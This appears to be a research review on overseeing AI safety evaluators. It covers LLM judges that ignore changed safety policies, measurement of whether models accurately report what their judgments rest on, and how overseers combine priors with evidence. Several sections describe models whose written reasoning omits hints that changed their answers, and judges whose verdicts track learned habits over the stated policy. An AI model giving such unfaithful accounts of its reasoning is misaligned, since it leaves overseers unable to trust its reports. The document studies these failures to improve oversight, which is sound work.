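Developers use language models as judges to label many requests and replies as safe or unsafe, and many safety claims rely on those labels. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges apply the safety policy in their instructions or the one they learned in training.

The researchers tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 70B and three models built for safety judgments. The main test set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had marked which sensitive topics each request touched on and how seriously, so the researchers could change the policy and work out the correct labels under the new one. One changed policy made all information about self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive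 topic unsafe, even in a neutral request for help.

The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Even if every change was correct, they made at most a third of the changes they should have. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because under the original policy the judges were about as accurate without the policy in the prompt as with it. They agreed with the human labels because the policy resembled what they had learned in training, not because they had followed it. A developer could therefore report high agreement with its own safety policy using judges that had hardly used the policy.

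Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the same requests into category A or category B, using the same boundary. This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy. So the judges could understand the new rules, but their learned idea of safety had interfered with applying them. The new prompt also listed what belonged in each category, topic by topic. That may also have helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a clearer layout made almost no difference under the original policy.

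An absurd policy that counted only ball sports as unsafe gave a similar result. Most judges labelled sports and other harmless topics without error, but the Claude models mislabelled 15% to 35% of the material that was harmful by ordinary standards and unrelated to ball sports. Many people would want a model to resist that rule, and a judge that accepts any definition of safety would be easy to misuse. The only fault here is that the verdict doesn't show the resistance.

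The judges did use new information when they didn't already have a firm view. The researchers wrote 194 English requests that depended on slang or events from after July 2025, too recent for most of the models to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and the score of one judge, Command A, by 0.19. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In the multilingual set, where the judges already knew most of the terms, explanations did not consistently help. Across both sets, judges were more likely to change a verdict when the request contained rarer words.

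Worked examples had little influence on most judges. Correct examples in the prompt raised the average F1 score on the multilingual set from 0.68 to 0.71, and examples with deliberately swapped labels still gave 0.69. On a public test set of replies to harmful requests, swapped labels lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.57, mostly because of a few weaker judges. Most judges' resistance to bad examples is reassuring, but it seems to come from making little use of any examples, including correct ones.

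These results loosely fit the idea of a prior with high resilience. The judges gave verdicts rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate how many observations their prior view of safety was equivalent to. The judges also had to answer without explaining their reasoning. Reasoning helped so much with coins and proteins that it might help here too, and a developer could test this by running the same changed policies with reasoning switched on. Until then, the safest check on a model judge is to change the policy in a way that should reverse some known verdicts and count how many the judge reverses.

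### Telling a model to start from a base rate

One way to try to make models combine a prior with evidence more reliably is to tell them to, as the Good Judgment Project's course taught people to do. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on four models, and later tried combined prompts and two reasoning models. Most prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. Prompts that mentioned base rates helped slightly, but telling a model to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts clearly worse.

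That last result seems at odds with the protein experiment, where models that reasoned applied Bayes' rule almost perfectly, but those models were given the prior and the likelihoods. A forecaster asked to be Bayesian about an election has to invent the likelihoods, and multiplying several invented numbers can easily give a worse answer than an overall impression. This is consistent with Potash's finding that answers assembled from parts were usually no more accurate than direct ones. Looking up a base rate requires only one number, which is sometimes available.

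Newer systems impose the structure from outside the language model. BED-LLM, a 2026 system for choosing informative questions, specifies much of the probability model itself instead of relying on the language model to update. Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models performed about as well when they did the whole update themselves. They still recommend keeping a written record of the current probabilities, so that people can inspect them and the model stays consistent between conversations.

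A slight gain in accuracy does not show that the models used the base rates they wrote about. In the Good Judgment Project, people's explanations improved more easily than their forecasts, and models have had far more practice at producing the text that a prompt asks for. Changing only the base rate would test whether the models use it. If a model reads that 10 of 50 earlier systems had dangerous goals, and in another conversation that 5 of 100 did, its final odds should differ by a factor of 4.75, however it interprets the audit. With the second evaluator's audit, its answers should be 2% and 0.4%. If it discusses each base rate carefully but answers 2% both times, it did not use the base rates in its estimates.

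## Experiments on whether people and models can report what their judgments rest on

An experimenter can measure how much a judge relies on the base rate by changing it and seeing how much the answer changes. To learn whether the judge can report this reliance accurately, the experimenter also has to ask the judge how much the base rate mattered and compare the reply with the measurement. Psychologists had used this method on clinicians and stockbrokers by 1971, and AI researchers now use a version of it on language models.

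### Comparing stated and measured weights

The experimenter gives a judge many cases whose features vary independently, then fits a regression to the judge's answers to estimate each feature's weight, which is how far the answer moves when that feature changes. The judge also reports how much each feature mattered, and the experimenter compares the reported weights with the estimated ones.

Suppose an evaluator estimates the chance that each of four AI models has dangerous goals. The base rate is 20% or 5%, and each model has either passed the audit from the earlier example (a likelihood ratio of 1/12.25) or not been audited.

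| Base rate | Audit | Bayes' rule | Evaluator's answer | Answer in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | 15% | −7.5 |
| 20% | Passed | 2% | 2% | −16.9 |
| 5% | None | 5% | 12% | −8.7 |
| 5% | Passed | 0.4% | 1.5% | −18.2 |

Cutting the base rate from 20% to 5% should lower the answer by 6.8 decibans. It lowered this evaluator's answers by only 1.2 on average, so the weight on the base rate is 1.2/6.8, or 0.18. The audit should lower the answer by 10.9 decibans. It lowered it by 9.4, so the weight on the audit is 0.87. Bayes' rule would give both a weight of 1. If the evaluator claims to have relied on both equally, the claim is wrong. Readers couldn't tell this from the second row, because the answer there is exactly right.

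These weights measure how much an answer changes, so, unlike the percentage shares of a single judgment, they do not depend on a choice of zero point.

The features must vary independently, or the regression cannot separate their effects. The answer falls by 10.6 decibans between the first row and the last. That fall could come from an evaluator who gave the audit a weight of 0.98 and ignored the base rate, or from one who gave the base rate a weight of 1.57 and ignored the audit. Real assessments have this problem whenever the models from worrying reference classes are also the ones that do badly in audits.

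A truthful report can look false if a study collects too few judgments. Some studies count a feature as used only if its weight differs significantly from zero. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis studies* argues that this ignores the risk of missing a real effect. Suppose the evaluator's answers vary at random by about 3 decibans. With 16 judgments split evenly between the two base rates, the standard error of the base-rate weight is 0.22, which is larger than the weight itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.09 takes about 100 judgments.

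*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes such studies as comparing two attempts to recover a judge's policy, one statistical and one verbal. When the two disagree, the statistical one may be wrong. Suppose an evaluator reads an audit only if the base rate is above 10%, but apart from that follows Bayes' rule. The four answers would be 20%, 2%, 5% and 5%, and the regression would give a weight of 0.20 to the base rate and 0.50 to the audit. Neither weight describes what the evaluator did, because the regression can only fit fixed weights. An evaluator who explained the rule correctly would therefore seem to lack self-knowledge.

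### People explain their judgments with theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

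Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by working out what could plausibly have caused it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, was attractive, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

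For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects. The outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98, so the participants could have relied on common knowledge about what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three ratings, the participants' correlations were −0.31 (liking), 0.14 (sympathy) and 0.11 (flexibility), and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

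The low correlations are weak evidence because each covers only five details. A correlation of 0.14 across five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Each participant also saw only one version of the application, so none could notice that a detail made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies show convincingly that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but not that people never have access to it.

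Nisbett and Wilson discuss a partial exception, a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein. In most of the studies it covered, clinical psychologists made diagnoses from personality-test scores or stockbrokers rated shares, and researchers compared the weights the participants said they gave each factor with weights estimated by regression. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all found some agreement too. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to professional training, since a clinician who has learned that one scale matters most can repeat this without examining their own judgments.

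Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to ask judges, before they see any cases, what weight they would give each factor and what weights a colleague would use. If those answers predict the judge's measured weights as well as the judge's later report does, the report adds nothing. The same control would suit AI evaluators who follow a written procedure. An evaluator might say "mostly the alignment assessment" because the procedure recommends it, and that would be true of anyone who followed the procedure. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate in professions with clear rules and continuing feedback, but AI safety so far has only some of the rules and little of the feedback.

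People may also know more about their weights than they can put into words. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people can recognise their own weighting even when they describe it poorly. Recognising it only requires noticing that a description fits, not turning a habit into numbers. An overseer could show the evaluator in the example several pairs of weights, including the pair 0.18 and 0.87, and ask which pair fits. This tests self-knowledge but doesn't replace measurement, because someone has to measure the weights first to include them among the choices.

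The results for doctors are less encouraging. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the policies researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors chose to look at before prescribing. The doctors looked at the information they rated as influential, but it did not match the information that influenced their prescriptions. A log of the files an evaluator opened could mislead an overseer in the same way, because it could match the evaluator's claims without showing what affected the estimate.

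More recent studies have found more accurate self-reports in people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants choose between options that varied on several attributes, then report the weight they had given each attribute and the method they had used, such as weighing all the attributes or following one of three shortcuts. Asking about the method helps when an evaluator follows a rule instead of using fixed weights. The correlation between reported and measured weights reached about 0.80, the highest yet found in people. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, also found that people could report their weights accurately. People seem to know a good deal about how they choose between options with clearly labelled attributes, but much less about influences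 that nobody would think of as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings in the row.

### What clinicians believe before and after a test

A researcher can also ask for the prior directly, before the judge sees the evidence. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) did this in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* with 553 primary-care clinicians in the United States, most of them doctors. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the clinician in effect used.

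One description was of a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. The median clinician gave him a 20% chance of a urinary tract infection before a urine culture and 80% after a positive one. The published evidence supports at most 1% before the culture and about 8% after. The clinicians' median likelihood ratio was 9.0, which is exactly what the evidence supports, so the whole error was in the prior. Converting the medians for all four conditions into decibans shows where the clinicians went wrong.

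| Condition | Prior too high by | Positive test overweighted by |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7 to 11 | 3 |
| Breast cancer | 12 to 14 | 1 to 5 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 4 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| Urinary tract infection | 14 or more | 0 |

After a positive test, clinicians' median estimates for ischaemia and urinary infection were similar, at 70% and 80%, and both were far too high. Better figures on how common the disease is would correct most of the error for urinary infection, but correcting the one for ischaemia also requires teaching clinicians that a positive exercise stress test is weak evidence. The separate estimates also revealed a mistake about negative mammograms, which should lower the odds of breast cancer at least fourfold but did not change the median clinician's estimate at all.

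These results make a good case for asking evaluators for their priors before they see the test results. But the survey cannot show that a clinician's final estimate rested on the prior they gave, because the likelihood ratio is calculated from those two answers. Responses to one textbook question in the survey suggest that it might not have. In the question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Anyone asked for the prior could have copied 0.1% from the question, but the median answer for the probability of disease after a positive result was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, and 95% is what one gets by starting from even odds instead of 0.1%.

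### Teaching models preferences without naming them

Language models are trained on many explanations of how people choose homes and holidays, so a model could describe its own choices plausibly by repeating common sense. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models preferences that could not be guessed from common sense.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between options of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples contained the options and the choice but not the weights.

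The models next made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers ran a regression on these choices to get the measured weights. They used separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their choices, to ask the models to imagine making such a decision and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character.

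The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on their native choices, which were decisions for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on.

| Correlation between reported and measured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
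| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native choices, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native choices, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the control that Nisbett and Wilson wanted. The original models had the same common sense as the fine-tuned ones, yet their reports were almost useless, so common sense cannot explain the 0.54 and 0.50. The last row, on native choices, matters most to an overseer, because nobody will have trained an AI evaluator's habits into it from known weights. Training raised the share of variation in the measured weights that the reports could account for from about a fifth to a half. But common sense could explain accurate reports here, because a model might have learned to state the ordinary preferences it shares with most people. To rule this out, researchers would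 need to compare the model's reports with another model's guesses about its preferences.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices might instead have taught the models to describe those preferences correctly. If the reports are accurate, the difference matters little to an overseer, unless the models meet a situation where the stored description no longer matches what they do.

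Correlation would also be a poor way to score a prior-evidence split. With only two weights, the correlation is always 1 or −1 (unless the two are equal). An evaluator with true weights of 0.18 and 0.87 could report 0.6 and 0.7 and still get a correlation of 1. Researchers need to measure how far each reported weight is from the true one instead.

### When accurate reports appear

A model can choose in line with a preference without being able to report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose in line with the new preferences, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. Two mid-sized models' reports were negatively correlated with their choices.

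The researchers then trained another copy of the largest model more gently and compared it at two points in training. At the earlier point, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At the later point, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had not trained it on reports in between. A developer who checked an evaluator's self-reports once could therefore be badly wrong about how accurate the next version's are, even if the two versions made almost the same judgments.

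The change seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are stored. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and removing the fine-tuning from a few layers at a time showed that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available before the layers that produce the words. To test this, they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to give accurate reports. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

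Researchers also looked for a way to judge a report's accuracy without reading it. They trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each, so that both members of a pair chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they scored how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that an accurate report draws on the same stored information as the choice.

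Every accurate reporter in the comparison was built on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so longer training could have caused both the accuracy and the similarity. The test would still be valuable if it worked on AI evaluators, because it checks whether a report and a judgment have a common source, which a plausible explanation alone can't show.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

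An overseer may care less about how a model generally weighs evidence than about what its answer would have been without a particular piece of evidence. If asked this about the clean audit, the second evaluator, who put the chance of dangerous goals at 2% after seeing it, should answer 20%.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an answer depended on a hint. They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions, worded so that it changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

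| Who predicted Qwen3-8B's answers | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so its predictions nearly always gave the hint no role. The shoppers likewise denied that the position of the stockings had mattered. After training, Qwen predicted its own behavior far better than an outsider with the same training could, so it passes a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test.

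The trained copy was describing the original model, though, and training had changed the copy, so the model was not strictly describing itself. In another task, describing what patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to, two closely related models did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B, a related model nine times its size, did worse on most measures. The advantage appears to come from similar internal workings. A developer could therefore use a closely related model to explain an evaluator's judgment, but that model may well share the evaluator's faults.

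*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures how much a model's statement about what influenced its answer improves on an outsider's guess. The researchers gave models questions along with outside information that suggested an answer, and looked at cases where the model had adopted the suggestion. A simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78 at predicting whether the suggestion had caused the model's answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's statement raised the score to 0.87, so the statement helped, but most of the improvement over chance was possible without it.

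Training helped most with the kinds of influence it covered. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by 0.21 for the output of a software tool and 0.15 for another AI's answer, both of which were in the training. They rose by only 0.04 for hidden metadata and 0.08 for a user's claim to be an expert, neither of which was in the training. These gains were smaller partly because the untrained model already did better on these two. A developer who trains an evaluator to admit being swayed by an audit should not assume that it will also admit being swayed by the developer's opinion.

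*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment on a question similar to separating prior from evidence. The experiment set what a model had learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, against text in the prompt claiming that the capital was Rome. The original researchers measured inside the model how strongly it held each belief and sorted the results into three levels. They then showed the model some examples and asked it to predict the level for new cases. It succeeded, which seemed to show that it could sense the strength of its own beliefs.

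Singh and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the model's initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The table shows how often the models and the classifiers predicted the right level.

| Correct predictions | Strength of the learned belief | Strength of the belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B about itself | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier for Llama | 50% | 55% |
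| Gemma 3 27B about itself | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

The models did no better than the classifier, so they may have been guessing from how familiar the names were. Their success is therefore not evidence that they have access to their beliefs, though they may still have it. An AI evaluator that reports a strong prior about a famous model family and a weak one about an obscure start-up could be relying on the same kind of cue.

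Singh and colleagues' second condition for claims of introspection is that the model must represent its own states as such, not just react to them. This condition matters more for understanding minds than for oversight. If an evaluator can, by silently redoing the judgment, work out what it would have answered without the audit, its report is just as useful as one based on self-observation.

### What written reasoning leaves out

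Li, Guo and colleagues took their hint task from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. In that study, models often failed to mention a hint in their written reasoning even when it had changed their answer. The omission matters because overseers of current models rely heavily on this reasoning, which is usually their only account of a judgment.

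This is compatible with Plunkett's results because the two studies measure different things. Plunkett and colleagues point out that research on written reasoning tests whether a model volunteers what influenced it, while their own experiments tested what it could report when asked about specific factors. A model could leave a factor out of its written reasoning and still report it accurately when asked directly.

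The experiments also tested different influences. Plunkett's models had learned stable preferences from thousands of examples, and the prompt listed the attributes to report on. A hint affects only one answer, and many readers would consider it a poor reason for that answer, so a model that has learned to write convincing justifications may leave it out. The scores do not conflict, since many individual reports can be badly wrong even when the correlation is 0.7.

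Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. In the coin experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues, for example, the answer nearly always followed from the written counts, even when the counts were wrong. A model doesn't need to write down a hint, because it can follow the hint without calculating anything. A written base rate may or may not be part of a calculation. An evaluator that writes "10 of 50, so odds of 1:4" and multiplies by the audit's likelihood ratio probably used the base rate, but one that discusses earlier models for a paragraph and then states a probability may not have.

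The problem persists in the newest systems. Anthropic had to withdraw the conclusion about simulations that it had drawn from Mythos 5's written reasoning. As with the hints, researchers found the error by changing the supposed cause and watching whether the behaviour changed.

### How to test a safety evaluator's report

The experiments above concern condos, job applicants, diseases and trivia. None tests a judgment about AI safety by varying a base rate and an audit independently, then checking the evaluator's account of how much each mattered. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods.

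Each evaluator, human or AI, would read short files about fictional AI models. The files would pair each of four base rates (1, 5, 20 or 50 dangerous models in every 100 earlier ones) with each of four audit results (a failure, a pass on a worthless audit, a pass on a weak one and a pass on a strong one). Every file would give the rates at which the audit passes dangerous and harmless models, so Bayes' rule gives a correct answer for each of the 16 combinations. The wide range of base rates makes the weights easier to estimate. If answers vary by 3 decibans, the standard error of the base-rate weight would be about 0.10 with 16 files, less than half the error with base rates of only 5% and 20%.

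An AI evaluator should judge each file in a fresh conversation, which makes it easy to repeat the test hundreds of times. People remember earlier files, and seeing the base rate change between files may alert them to its importance. Some participants should therefore see only one file each, as real evaluators do, so that researchers can compare groups shown different base rates.

After each judgment, the evaluator would state its prior and the weight it gave the audit. The researchers would turn this statement into predictions and test them on altered versions of the same file. Suppose the evaluator with weights of 0.18 and 0.87 answers 2% and gives the textbook explanation that it started from a prior of 20% and subtracted 10.9 decibans for the audit.

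| Change to the file | Answer the explanation predicts | Actual answer | Error in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audit | 20% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Cut the base rate to 5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5.5 |

The explanation does well on the first check but badly on the second. The experiment has to vary both parts, because anyone who tested only what happens without the audit would conclude that the evaluator understood its own judgment.

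The experiment also needs Nisbett and Wilson's controls. Before seeing any files, evaluators would say how much weight they expect to give the base rate and the case-specific evidence, and other people and models would guess those weights from a description of the task. The researchers could also add an irrelevant detail to half of the files, such as a remark that the developer hopes to launch soon, and check whether evaluators who were swayed by it report its influence.

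If evaluators' reports predict the altered answers better than the outsiders' guesses, the reports contain information that an overseer could not easily get elsewhere. If the reports only match the guesses, a description of the standard procedure would be just as useful. If the reports do worse, the developer should publish the measured weights instead. The accuracy of Qwen's reports changed so much within a single training run that a developer would have to repeat the test for every new version of an AI evaluator.

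## Studies of whether a separate report helps the person who decides

An evaluator can accurately describe the basis for a judgment without helping the overseer make a better decision about whether to deploy a model. Courts, hospitals, intelligence agencies and designers of machine-learning tools have all had to present background expectations and new evidence to someone who must act on both. Researchers have studied the results, but they have seldom compared a report that separates the two with one that combines them.

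### Likelihood ratios in court

Forensic experts often report only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the judge or jury. According to Mackor and Prakken, the usual justification is that experts lack the expertise to set the prior. A DNA analyst can say how often a profile would match an unrelated person, but has not heard the witnesses and does not know how many other people could have committed the crime. Also, if an analyst had heard about a weak alibi and quietly allowed for it, the court would then count the alibi a second time.

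This leaves the court with the hard task of choosing a prior. Suppose a partial DNA profile has a likelihood ratio of 2,000. If 100 people could equally well have left the trace, the probability that it came from the suspect is 95%. If a million people could have, the probability is 0.2%. Legal scholars still disagree about which prior a court should use. Meester and Stevens say that a prior presumed by law has "bizarre" consequences, and they prefer one taken from the context of the case. Dahlman and Kolflaath reply, in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior and Bizarre Consequences*, that a contextual prior has the same consequences.

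Lay people do not follow Bayes' rule when they use such ratios. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, gave students and online recruits a summary of a theft trial. The researchers varied the strength of the forensic evidence and whether the expert stated it in words or as a number. Participants changed their minds much less than the rule requires. When the evidence weakly supported guilt, they tended to become less convinced of guilt, and this effect was clearest when the expert used words.

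One explanation is that people expect a prosecutor to bring strong evidence, so when they see a weak item they assume there is nothing better. An overseer could make the same mistake with a weak warning sign. Suppose an evaluator reports transcripts that are 1.5 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. An overseer who started at 20% should move to 27%, but one who expected much worse might feel reassured and end up below 20%. Printing the resulting probability next to the ratio would at least show whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability.

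The boundary between prior and evidence may also affect what readers conclude. A juror in the Sally Clark case who heard only the likelihood ratio would have heard either 850,000 or 1, depending on the expert's layout, although the probability of murder is 33% either way. The case of the Dutch couple prosecuted over their car-park collisions may be a real example. The court that first convicted them cited the forensic report and also an insurers' study from another case. The study's argument was that 15 collisions in nine years were too unlikely to be coincidence and so must have had another cause. This ignores how few people cause 15 collisions on purpose. Mackor and Prakken think the court accepted this flawed argument, but the court also had witness statements pointing to intent, and no one knows whether a different layout would have changed its reasoning.

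At Clark's trial, the ratio was also wrong. The paediatrician Roy Meadow took a chance of about 1 in 8,500 for one natural death and multiplied it by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that this treats the deaths as independent, although two babies in one family may share a cause. The later figure of 1 in 850,000 implies that, after one such death, the chance of another is 1 in 100. With the same prior, Meadow's figure would give a 98% probability of murder instead of 33%. A court that received the ratio separately could still be badly misled unless it also learned that Meadow had assumed independence.

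The case for withholding the prior is weaker in AI oversight than in court. A court hears evidence that the forensic expert has not heard, whereas a developer usually knows far more than an overseer about how earlier models behaved. An overseer who received only a likelihood ratio would have to guess the prior, which the developer is best placed to supply. Mackor and Prakken argue that even in court the expert can say something about the prior, because an expert who can estimate how improbable a coincidence is when calculating the ratio can supply the same number for the prior.

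### Radiologists who count the same shadow twice

The most detailed experiment on combining separate sources comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

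The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions with theirs would have beaten 86%. Showing radiologists the predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability and did harm when they gave it an intermediate one. Showing radiologists the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

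Agarwal and colleagues explain this by modeling a radiologist's final log-odds as a weighted sum of the radiologist's own log-odds and the weight of evidence in the AI's prediction. A perfect Bayesian would give both a weight of 1, after allowing for any overlap. The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

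Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as probable in those who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds of disease from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The AI's estimate uses the same shadow and no other evidence about the patient, so it is also 31% and gives the radiologist no new information.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's figure | Final probability |
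|---|---|
| Recognises that it reflects the same shadow | 31% |
| Treats it as independent evidence, at full weight | 64% |
| Treats it as independent, with the weights found in the experiment | 41% |

The radiologist in the last row trusts the AI far too little but still overestimates the risk, because they count the shadow twice, once in full and once in part.

Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance of disease and the AI's figure is 25%. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for an X-ray this suspicious, the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would compare 25% with the 10% base rate, treat it as evidence of disease and, with the weights from the experiment, raise the estimate to 66%. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, when the AI's figure was between 20% and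 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap gave an adjustment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

Underweighting the AI could not have caused this damage alone, because a person who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still improves it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that an informative AI signal can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

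The radiologists knew that the algorithm used only the X-ray, had studied fifty examples of its output, and had passed a comprehension test. So naming the sources in an AI risk report may not stop readers from counting the same evidence twice. An overseer who has read some of a model's transcripts, and then receives an audit score based on the same transcripts, is in much the same position. The overseer needs to know what the score adds to what they have already read. In many cases the evaluator should calculate this and give the overseer the total along with its parts.

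Agarwal and colleagues suggest the more drastic remedy of having either the AI or the radiologist decide each case, and rarely letting the radiologist decide with the AI's help. This suits a hospital with thousands of similar X-rays, where researchers can find out which cases each handles better. Overseers of frontier models have too few past decisions to find this out.

The gain from patient history suggests giving overseers information they lack, although the experiment can't show whether the history helped because it was new or because it was presented as facts rather than as a probability. Changing the format of the AI's advice may not be enough, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested AI recommendations without probabilities and again found that people gave them too little weight.

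Experience might help more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed doctors who used AI in real clinical work to detect blood clots in the lungs. Disagreement between the doctors and the AI fell sharply after the system arrived and then levelled off. The doctors may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have begun to defer to it. Falling disagreement between an overseer and an AI evaluator would be just as ambiguous.

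### Confidence and likelihood in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies already require something close to a prior-evidence split, expressed in words. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but did not explain what "high confidence" meant. Nobody found the weapons after the invasion. The National Intelligence University traces today's rules to that failure and to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led Congress to demand that analysts express their uncertainty properly.

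The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments. If a conclusion depends on an assumption, they should say so, explain what follows if the assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their minds. They must also distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

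The directive ties each likelihood phrase to a range of probabilities. "Very unlikely", which Anthropic used without a number in its risk reports, means 5% to 20%. A 2% chance of dangerous goals would be "remote" or "almost no chance", the phrases for 1% to 5%. The scale has no phrase for anything below 1%. AI overseers may need to distinguish 0.5% from 0.01%, and they would have to extend the scale to do so.

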